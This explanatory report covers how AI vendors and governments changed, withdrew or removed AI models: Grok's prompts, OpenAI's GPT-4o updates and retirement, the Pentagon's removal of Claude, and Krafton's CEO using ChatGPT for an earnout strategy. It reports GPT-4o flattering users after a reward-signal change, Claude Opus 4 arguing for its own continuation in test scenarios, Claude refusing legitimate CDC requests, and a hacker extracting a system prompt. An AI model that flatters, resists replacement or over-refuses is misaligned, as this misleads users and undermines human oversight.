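Grok's most serious legal trouble has come from images. In December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk himself, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the company ignored staff warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). A state would find it much harder to sue over a chatbot's political slant, which American law probably protects as speech.

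Shareholders have little power over Musk either. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, says that his shares let him elect a majority of the board. The company also plans to use exemptions from some of the usual governance rules for listed companies. Investors who dislike his changes to Grok can sell their shares but can't outvote him.

### Does xAI still publish its prompts?

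The prompts are still on GitHub, but xAI appears to have stopped updating them. In September 2026, its page there showed updates to other projects that month, but dated the last change to the prompt collection to 18 November 2025. By April 2026, Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products.

xAI has probably edited Grok's instructions since November 2025, as it sometimes changed them several times in one week. Musk also said in March 2026 that he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up". Anyone repeating the Times's test on the Grok of late 2026 would have only the old instructions to work with.

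xAI has reduced its visibility in other ways, whatever its reasons. In March 2026 it stopped the bot on X from answering public questions from people without a paid subscription, as Futurism's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* reported. This presumably leaves fewer public answers for anyone to compare. xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, Grokipedia, seems to have stopped updating its articles on 24 April without any announcement, and DiResta and Robertson (2026) described the halt more than three months later.

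In October 2026, Musk said that a product called Grok Bot would also use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to get users the best outcome (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). When Claude writes an answer, xAI can still write the instructions, but it can't retrain the model.

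## GPT-4o: retrained, withdrawn and retired

xAI changed Grok's answers mainly by rewriting its instructions. OpenAI changed GPT-4o, for a long time the default model in ChatGPT, by retraining it, and later took it away altogether. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so every change had a very large audience.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and then updated its personality and helpfulness every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such an update works. Engineers first train the model on good answers written by people or by other models, and then retrain it on scores given to its own answers. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's published rulebook, and whether users like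 it. Engineers choose how much each signal counts.

In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, including some to the model's memory of past chats, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

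This is the selection effect, produced by the choices of millions of people. It could make the model a flatterer even if nobody at OpenAI wanted one and no user asked for one.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its *Model Release Notes* entry dated that Friday, it presented "subtle changes to the way it responds" as improvements. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

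Outsiders could see that the answers had changed but had little way to find out why. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked GPT-4o into revealing its system prompt before and after the rollback, and that he pointed to differences that might explain the flattery. OpenAI said the main cause was in the training, which nobody could have discovered by reading a prompt. Without the company's explanation, people might have settled on the wrong one.

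### Why OpenAI's tests passed it

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave generally good results, and the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some staff who tested it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and none named sycophancy as the problem. The tests required for a release did not measure sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's rulebook prohibited models from flattering users.

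OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the vague unease of a few experienced people. It went with the numbers and later called this "the wrong call". People who enjoy agreement will rate an agreeable model highly, so the user trial had the same bias as the thumbs-up buttons and was unlikely to catch the fault they had helped to cause.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, to add sycophancy tests, and to let volunteers try some updates early. Because it had not properly announced this update, it also promised to announce even subtle ones and explain their known limitations.

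OpenAI has since published many small changes, including a January 2026 edit to the system prompt of a later model, GPT-5.2, to make its default personality more conversational. It took longer to disclose another change that month. On 10 January it cut the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning before it answered, on the grounds that users preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also cut reasoning time in the setting meant for long reasoning, so customers who had chosen that setting got less reasoning than before for 25 days. The release notes did not mention either cut until 4 February, when OpenAI corrected the mistake.

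### Withdrawn and returned, August 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. GPT-5 came with a router that selects one of several models to answer each question, so in principle users no longer needed to choose a model from a menu. Willison noted that there was no notice period. Once an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it, and existing conversations reopened with the new model.

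Users protested immediately. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, called the protest a "product and trust crisis" and described users mourning models that had served them as therapists and friends. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and praised its "warmth and understanding that felt... human". *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that some subscribers cancelled.

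OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced within days that GPT-4o would come back, and by 12 August every paying user could select it again. He said that if OpenAI ever retired the model, "we will give plenty of notice", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). People on the free plan, who had no subscription to cancel, did not get it back.

### Passed to another model, message by message

In September, some people who had chosen GPT-4o found that GPT-5 was answering them. *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, objected that the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" while another model replied. The poster would accept GPT-5 but wanted to know which model was answering. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that nobody could turn off the switching and quoted a subscriber who complained of "silent overrides".

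Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He wrote that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might send a single message to a model built to handle it with more care, then switch back to the model the user had chosen. ChatGPT would disclose which model was active if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

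The purpose was defensible, since a model that validates whatever it hears can harm someone in distress. OpenAI had also announced a version of the plan earlier that month, but The Decoder pointed out that the announcement concerned moments of "acute distress", a much narrower category than any emotional topic. Altman had promised in August that ChatGPT would display which model was answering. OpenAI later described a "Used GPT-5" note that sometimes appears under a redirected reply, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025).

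Routing sends a small share of a user's messages to a different model from the one they picked, so it is harder to notice than a full replacement. OpenAI used it to make sensitive conversations safer. An office could use it to send only questions about a minister's budget, for example, to a more agreeable model, and staff who tested the adviser on other subjects would find it unchanged.

### The retirement of 2026

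On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but users got 15 days. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and university customers could keep using the model until 3 April inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that they had set up for their own purposes.

OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But it had restored the model only for paying users, so if the figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, most of those counted couldn't have chosen GPT-4o, and the share among those who could was higher. Even 0.1% of 500 million people would be half a million.

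OpenAI acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating, but this time it did not reverse the decision. It had already given the protesters part of what they wanted in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it said their feedback had helped shape. Those models had improved personalities and settings that let users adjust the warmth of the answers. They continued GPT-4o's manner, much as Jaworski continued Cox's investigation after Cox was dismissed in 1973.

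### What the users were defending

The August protest shows that replacing a model can hurt its vendor when enough people are attached to it. Few dismissed officials have had as many people demand their return as GPT-4o did. OpenAI lost some subscribers, publicly reversed its decision within days, and kept GPT-4o running for another six months. Anthropic, which has the same problem, estimates that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with the number of models.

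But the complaints reporters quoted were far more about warmth and companionship than about honest advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) described a model known for its "people-pleasing communication style". A VentureBeat article about OpenAI's plans for developers relayed the argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself a sign of what was wrong with it, because the model had learned to please people and those people then defended it.

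That argument needs some qualification, because the model people defended in August was not the one that had embarrassed OpenAI in April. The company had restored a more balanced version in between. Some users also had practical reasons for defending GPT-4o, such as preferring it for creative work or finding GPT-5's answers worse. A model can also be both warm and candid. The MIT researchers whose work LaMontagne describes suggest that people sometimes respond better to advice delivered kindly, so a warm model that gets its facts right could be a very good adviser.

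Still, people defend whatever they have become attached to. In March 2023 the Israeli strikers were defending a minister who had just delivered an unwelcome warning that many of them agreed with, while ChatGPT's users were defending a model that made them feel understood. If OpenAI had replaced an agreeable model with a blunter and more accurate one, it might have met the same protest, and it would have had a commercial reason to back down. The April trial suggests that users would resist a modest move towards flattery less, since those who tried that update liked it.

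### What vendors promise when they retire a model

OpenAI's formal notice policy applies to its API. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*. An older copy gave the figure as six months, with a footnote.

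| Model | Where | Announced | Removal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | August 2025 | same day | none |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-4o, two dated versions | OpenAI's API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
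| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic's API | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's API | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

OpenAI has become more generous to ChatGPT users since 2025, though it seems to decide case by case. It gave API developers about half the notice for GPT-4o that it promises in its policy for generally available models, and it listed no safety or compliance reason. One developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". By mid-November the complaint had 200 views and no replies. Developers can evidently lose a model without the uproar that followed when ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o.

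Anthropic gave about two months' notice for its first model retirements, in 2024, about six months for those announced in the first half of 2025, and 60 to 62 days for every one since December 2025. It also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after launch.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thought these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI's retirement notices contain no comparable promise.

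One of Anthropic's reasons is how models react to removal. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values, and behaved badly when the test left it no other option. This is the closest evidence here on how an AI adviser responds to a threat of dismissal, but the tests found resistance, not softer advice, so they don't show that the threat deters candor.

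Keeping the weights lets the company undo a retirement. Anthropic did something close to that with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but left available to paying users and, on request, through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that other models may not get the same treatment. Even if the weights are kept, outsiders can compare an old adviser with its replacement only if the vendor grants access.

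An organisation that has trained its own version of a vendor's model has less security than these policies suggest. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions customers have trained from it. From 6 January 2027, its remaining self-service customers will also be unable to start training new ones. A ministry that had spent months training a version of GPT-4.1 to challenge its assumptions would have to find another way to reproduce it.

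### Models built for governments

Neither company's published policy mentions models built for governments. On a plain reading, Anthropic's commitments to give 60 days' notice and keep weights would not cover a model that only government customers use, because it is neither publicly released nor used internally at Anthropic. OpenAI might treat a government version as a specialised variant and give three months' notice, but its examples are all commercial products. Agencies that reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's service are also subject to the retirement dates those companies set.

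Governments may well negotiate contracts with better terms than the public policies offer. But those terms would require the vendor to warn the government, and the public would learn of a retirement only if the vendor or the government announced it.

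## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump announced on social media that he was ordering every federal agency, including the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, to stop using the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. The lawsuits made public emails, memos and internal notices that outsiders would otherwise probably never have read.

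### A contract with two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version made for national security customers. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other American AI companies signed contracts with the same maximum value that month, according to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

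Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later listed the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

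In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very serious, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

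Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it preferred. The two sides were also arguing in public. In January, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, and Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

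Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

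Amodei refused publicly on the Thursday.

### The order and the paperwork

Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal power to order this.

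Agencies reacted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude that day, and the director of the housing finance regulator announced on X that his agency was dropping Anthropic's products. Internal instructions in the court record show that the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to take Claude off its website so that nobody could see or use it, and that the Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks.

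The formal reasons for the designation came after the decision. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

The letters relied on different laws, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One used Section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the Pentagon's own national security systems, and Anthropic challenged that designation before Lin in San Francisco. The other used Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

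### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. A week later the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, made Claude available again to agencies. The appeals court declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, in a passage that MeriTalk quotes. (The United States was then at war with Iran.)

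On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. She found that the government had punished the company for speaking, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied mainly on the government's own words and dates. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had increased because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government acted a day after Amodei's public refusal, although the private negotiations had stayed polite throughout.

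The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin didn't accept this. The two exclusions had been in the usage policy for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and never recorded a supply chain concern.

The technical case against Anthropic also changed during the lawsuit. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. By late March, Michael was instead warning that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin pointed out that the department tests each new version before approving it, and that almost any software supplier could try to hide something in an update.

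She also held that Section 3252 didn't apply. It concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she read it as aimed at hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Hegseth had also skipped steps the law required. He didn't tell Congress about any milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment, which should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, was written by Michael while he was negotiating the contract. In 1973 Gesell also faulted a department for breaking its own regulation.

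Lin's ruling didn't oblige the Pentagon to use Claude. She wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic had never disputed that.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the Section 4713 designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Both are Trump nominees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, dissented.

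The majority asked whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, not whether it was right, and resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because national security was involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It then relied on three kinds of evidence:

- Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.
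- Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would breach Claude's terms of use.
- Anthropic itself acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas's conclusion that the department reasonably feared the company might use this ability against work it considered authorised.

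The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

The two courts differed mainly over motive. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions and saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But it read Section 4713 as covering any supplier who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, whatever the supplier's reasons, and took "manipulate" to mean roughly "arrange, operate, or control". Henderson thought that Section 4713 required the same malicious intent as Section 3252, and that Hegseth therefore could not use it against Anthropic.

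The majority also rejected the retaliation claim and excused the lack of notice, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to passages from Anthropic's petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This rule favors the principal, who doesn't have to listen first if he can show that he had already made up his mind. In June the Supreme Court had required notice for Lisa Cook.

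Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The objection has some force, because every vendor trains its models and most train them to refuse some requests. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the designation remained in force.

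### The government's argument

A military can't rely on a tool that may refuse a lawful order. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas raising the prospect that an over-restricted model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the exclusions. If that is accurate, it was a bad arrangement for a commander under fire.

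Michael made a simpler argument on television in November. He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, so the Pentagon's suppliers, who are largely weapons developers, couldn't use Claude for what the Pentagon needed (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the interview). He described the terms more broadly than the court record does, since the exclusions still in dispute concerned only autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, criticised Lin's ruling on similar grounds. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that Lin had underrated the uncertainty created by a company's control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

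The democratic argument from *Trump v. Slaughter* can also be made here, since voters elected the president, not Amodei. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and replied that his exclusions concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations.

All this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but not for the Treasury to stop using Claude or for Hegseth to forbid a contractor to use it in work unrelated to defence.

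### The requests Claude refused

The court record contains little evidence that Claude ever stopped the military from doing anything. The refusals in the record happened in 2025 at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the ordinary commercial model, which has more safeguards than Claude Gov, declined some prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the outcome.

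In a second incident, an Anthropic executive made a remark to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software, and Michael took it as questioning whether the military should have used Claude in a particular operation. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

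The exclusions were promises in a contract, so they couldn't make Claude refuse anything. The majority was concerned about Anthropic's training, which could. A model trained to decline dangerous requests will sometimes decline a legitimate one, as Claude did at the CDC, and a later fix from the vendor would be little help to an official who was refused during an emergency.

Claude declined to help with some requests, but these refusals were not candid advice, and there is no evidence that it told an official anything unwelcome about a plan or a war.

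### Seven months to change a model

Many military and national security systems already used Claude, as did software that contractors sold to the government. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. By June Michael estimated that the department had completed about two-thirds of the move, and the final deadline was 29 September, seven months after Trump's order, according to MeriTalk.

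The Pentagon could replace Claude fairly quickly because it had other suppliers. Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced a deal to provide ChatGPT in classified military systems. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Michael told reporters that OpenAI's and Google's models were going into those networks with minimal disruption. According to O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026), Lockheed Martin, a large weapons maker, also expected little effect because no part of its work depended on a single model.

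Both had reasons to play the difficulty down. Michael had written the memo that justified the removal, and Lockheed wanted to keep its largest customer happy. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin about much worse problems, with contracts terminated, partnerships frozen and members having to re-engineer products they were selling to the government. The associations were supporting Anthropic in court, so they weren't neutral either.

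Some of the delay is unavoidable in any large organisation. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, it and its cloud providers test the model's security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Switching to another vendor's model presumably requires similar tests, and each program that sends questions to Claude has to be adjusted, while editing a system prompt requires neither.

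It is unclear whether the department removed everything by the deadline. When asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael said only that it was not using it for "war activities" or supply chain work. Other officials were eager for Anthropic's newer technology. The court record cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a model Anthropic had offered for cybersecurity.

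### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's losses are harder to measure. It told Lin that if the restrictions took full effect it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. Reuters later reported the company's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. No court has verified either figure, and Lin's blocks on the wider measures from March onwards must have prevented some of the damage.

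More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the dispute, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But the publicity also helped. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after Trump's order, according to the company. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

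Trump and Hegseth lost one lawsuit and drew criticism from former military leaders and some Republicans, among them a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. The Pentagon also gave up a model that Hegseth had praised. So far this seems to have done Trump and Hegseth little harm, and the appeals court let them keep the part of the ban that mattered most to the Pentagon.

### Who was being candid?

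The Pentagon removed Claude because of a disagreement over permitted uses. The record contains no complaint that Claude's assessments were too gloomy or contradicted official claims, and the department's feedback on its performance had been consistently positive. This makes the case quite different from Collins's or McEntarfer's. If the same model had come from a vendor that accepted all lawful uses, the Pentagon would presumably have kept it.

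The candour in the dispute came from Anthropic, the vendor. It told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for a use the Pentagon wanted to keep open, which suppliers rarely volunteer. Hegseth tolerated this message in private but punished the company a day after Amodei repeated it in public. Netanyahu's dismissal of Gallant in March 2023 followed almost the same timetable.

The selection effect can also operate on vendors. The Pentagon dropped the company that objected and turned to others, and Hegseth had already mentioned that other vendors never raised such concerns. OpenAI complicates this, because it said it had sought similar protections and later amended its agreement. The removal also seems likely to deter other vendors from objecting. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and the trade associations told her that their members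 feared similar treatment.

The removal was very public partly because Trump wanted an audience, but also because Anthropic could respond in ways a model can't. It published its refusal, hired lawyers and sued, which forced the government to give its reasons and show Anthropic the documents behind the designation for the first time.

A vendor's lawsuit also protects only what the vendor cares about, which here was its contracts, its reputation and its two exclusions. If a Pentagon office kept Claude Gov but told it to stop questioning the department's estimates of enemy losses, Anthropic wouldn't know there was anything to sue over, because it can't read the department's prompts.

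## AI advice behind closed doors: a company chief, GenAI.mil and the UAE cabinet

Anthropic could sue over the removal of Claude, but when a leader consults an AI adviser in private, there may be nobody with both a grievance and a right to see the documents. The three settings below had few outside observers, yet outsiders learned something about each.

| Setting | Who could see the advice at the time | How outsiders learned of it | Delay |
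|---|---|---|---|
| Krafton, a games company | The chief executive and the colleagues he messaged | A lawsuit over the people he fired | About five months |
| GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service | The person asking, and presumably administrators | A screenshot on Reddit | Days |
| The cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Ministers, and presumably whoever runs the system | The government announced the system, but apparently none of its advice | Same day |

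### Two warnings at Krafton

Krafton, a South Korean company, bought the American games studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more as an earnout, a payment that depends on how a business performs after its sale. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million over its best four quarters. Vice Chancellor Lori Will, a judge in Delaware's court for company disputes, the Court of Chancery, described the deal and its collapse in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026).

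The studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, kept control over when to release games. Krafton agreed that it could fire them only for serious causes, such as a felony or intentional dishonesty.

In spring 2025 the studio was preparing to release an early version of *Subnautica 2*, the sequel to its most successful game, in August. Krafton's finance staff forecast that the release would trigger a $191.8 million earnout, about twice what they thought the studio was worth to Krafton. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase of the studio and feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a pushover.

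Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, was candid with him. When some executives claimed the game wasn't ready, she told him it was not in such bad shape. On 2 June she warned him that Krafton would very probably still owe the earnout even if it fired the three men with cause, and that firing them could bring a lawsuit and damage its reputation.

Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He complained to Park that ChatGPT now "starts to answer" this way. The phrase suggests that earlier answers were more hopeful, but that may be an accident of translation, and Kim deleted the chat.

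At this point the AI adviser had done as well as the human one. It gave Kim an unwelcome answer on the question he cared about most, and the answer agreed with Park's. Kim punished neither of them. Park kept her seat on the studio's board when Krafton removed the three studio leaders from it.

### From a question to a plan

Kim asked ChatGPT for something else. Following its suggestion, he set up a task force called Project X, which was to negotiate a deal over the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked what to do if the negotiations failed. ChatGPT produced a strategy, and over the next month, Will found, Krafton followed most of it:

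- The strategy recommended repeating in public that quality and fans' trust came first. On 12 June Krafton posted a message on the studio's websites falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again. Kim had suggested that ChatGPT draft the message.
- It recommended locking down the rights to publish the game. Krafton shut the studio out of its account on Steam, the online store where most of its computer players would have bought the game.
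- It recommended preparing material for a legal defence. Krafton's lawyers sent the founders a letter demanding that they return to their old roles, and staff collected evidence of Cleveland's work on films.

The plan also combined hard legal and financial pressure with incentives for the studio's staff to stay, according to the lawyers' summary *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). On 27 June Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy, wrote to Kim that a takeover might be easier than a deal. Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton sent the three men termination letters on 1 July.

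Kim got past the unwelcome answer by changing the question, and did not have to edit a prompt or switch models. If a user asks whether he can avoid paying, a model may tell him that he probably can't. But if he asks what to do when the other side won't settle, his question assumes that he should try to avoid paying, and a model designed to be helpful will tend to work within that assumption. Will quoted only part of the strategy, so the rest may have repeated the warning about the earnout.

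Human advisers also do this. Krafton's lawyers wrote the letter and Yoon helped run the takeover. But Park could follow up on what she had told Kim on 2 June without being asked, which a chatbot doesn't do. In November she could also be questioned about it under oath.

At least one Krafton employee apparently kept his doubts from Kim. Thiago Oliveira, who supported the studio on Krafton's behalf, told a colleague he was starting to think people were inventing excuses not to pay. He may have been afraid to tell Kim, or may have had no reason to be in touch with him.

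### The deleted chats

The public learned about the ChatGPT conversations because the former shareholders of Unknown Worlds sued on 10 July 2025. Their lawyers described the conversations in a brief filed in early November, five months after Kim's exchange with Park. When PC Gamer's *Krafton CEO allegedly asked ChatGPT to help him find a way out* reported the claim, Krafton denied it and accused the studio's leaders of planning to delete their own ChatGPT records. Krafton had earlier told the court that it could not find the chats, and it called the search for them a last-ditch effort.

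Two weeks later Kim confirmed at the trial that he had used ChatGPT to get faster answers, "just like everyone else". He admitted deleting relevant chats, including the one in which ChatGPT answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. According to GamesRadar+'s *Krafton CEO confirms he "actually searched on ChatGPT" for "faster answers"*, he said he deleted them because he had learned OpenAI could use a company's information to train its models. The worry is reasonable, but it is also a convenient explanation from someone in a dispute over $250 million. Will recorded the deletion, but her orders included no separate penalty for it.

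Deleting the chats did not hide the advice because Kim had passed it on. He had told Park about the first answer and sent the strategy to Yoon, and the lawyers obtained those messages. If he had kept ChatGPT's answers to himself, the lawyers would have had far less to find.

The chatbot left Kim more exposed in one respect than a human adviser would have. The law firm Sidley warns in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that an executive's own prompts may not be privileged, in which case a court can order the company to hand them over. Conversations with a lawyer about legal advice usually are privileged, so Kim might have kept the same question out of court by asking Krafton's legal department.

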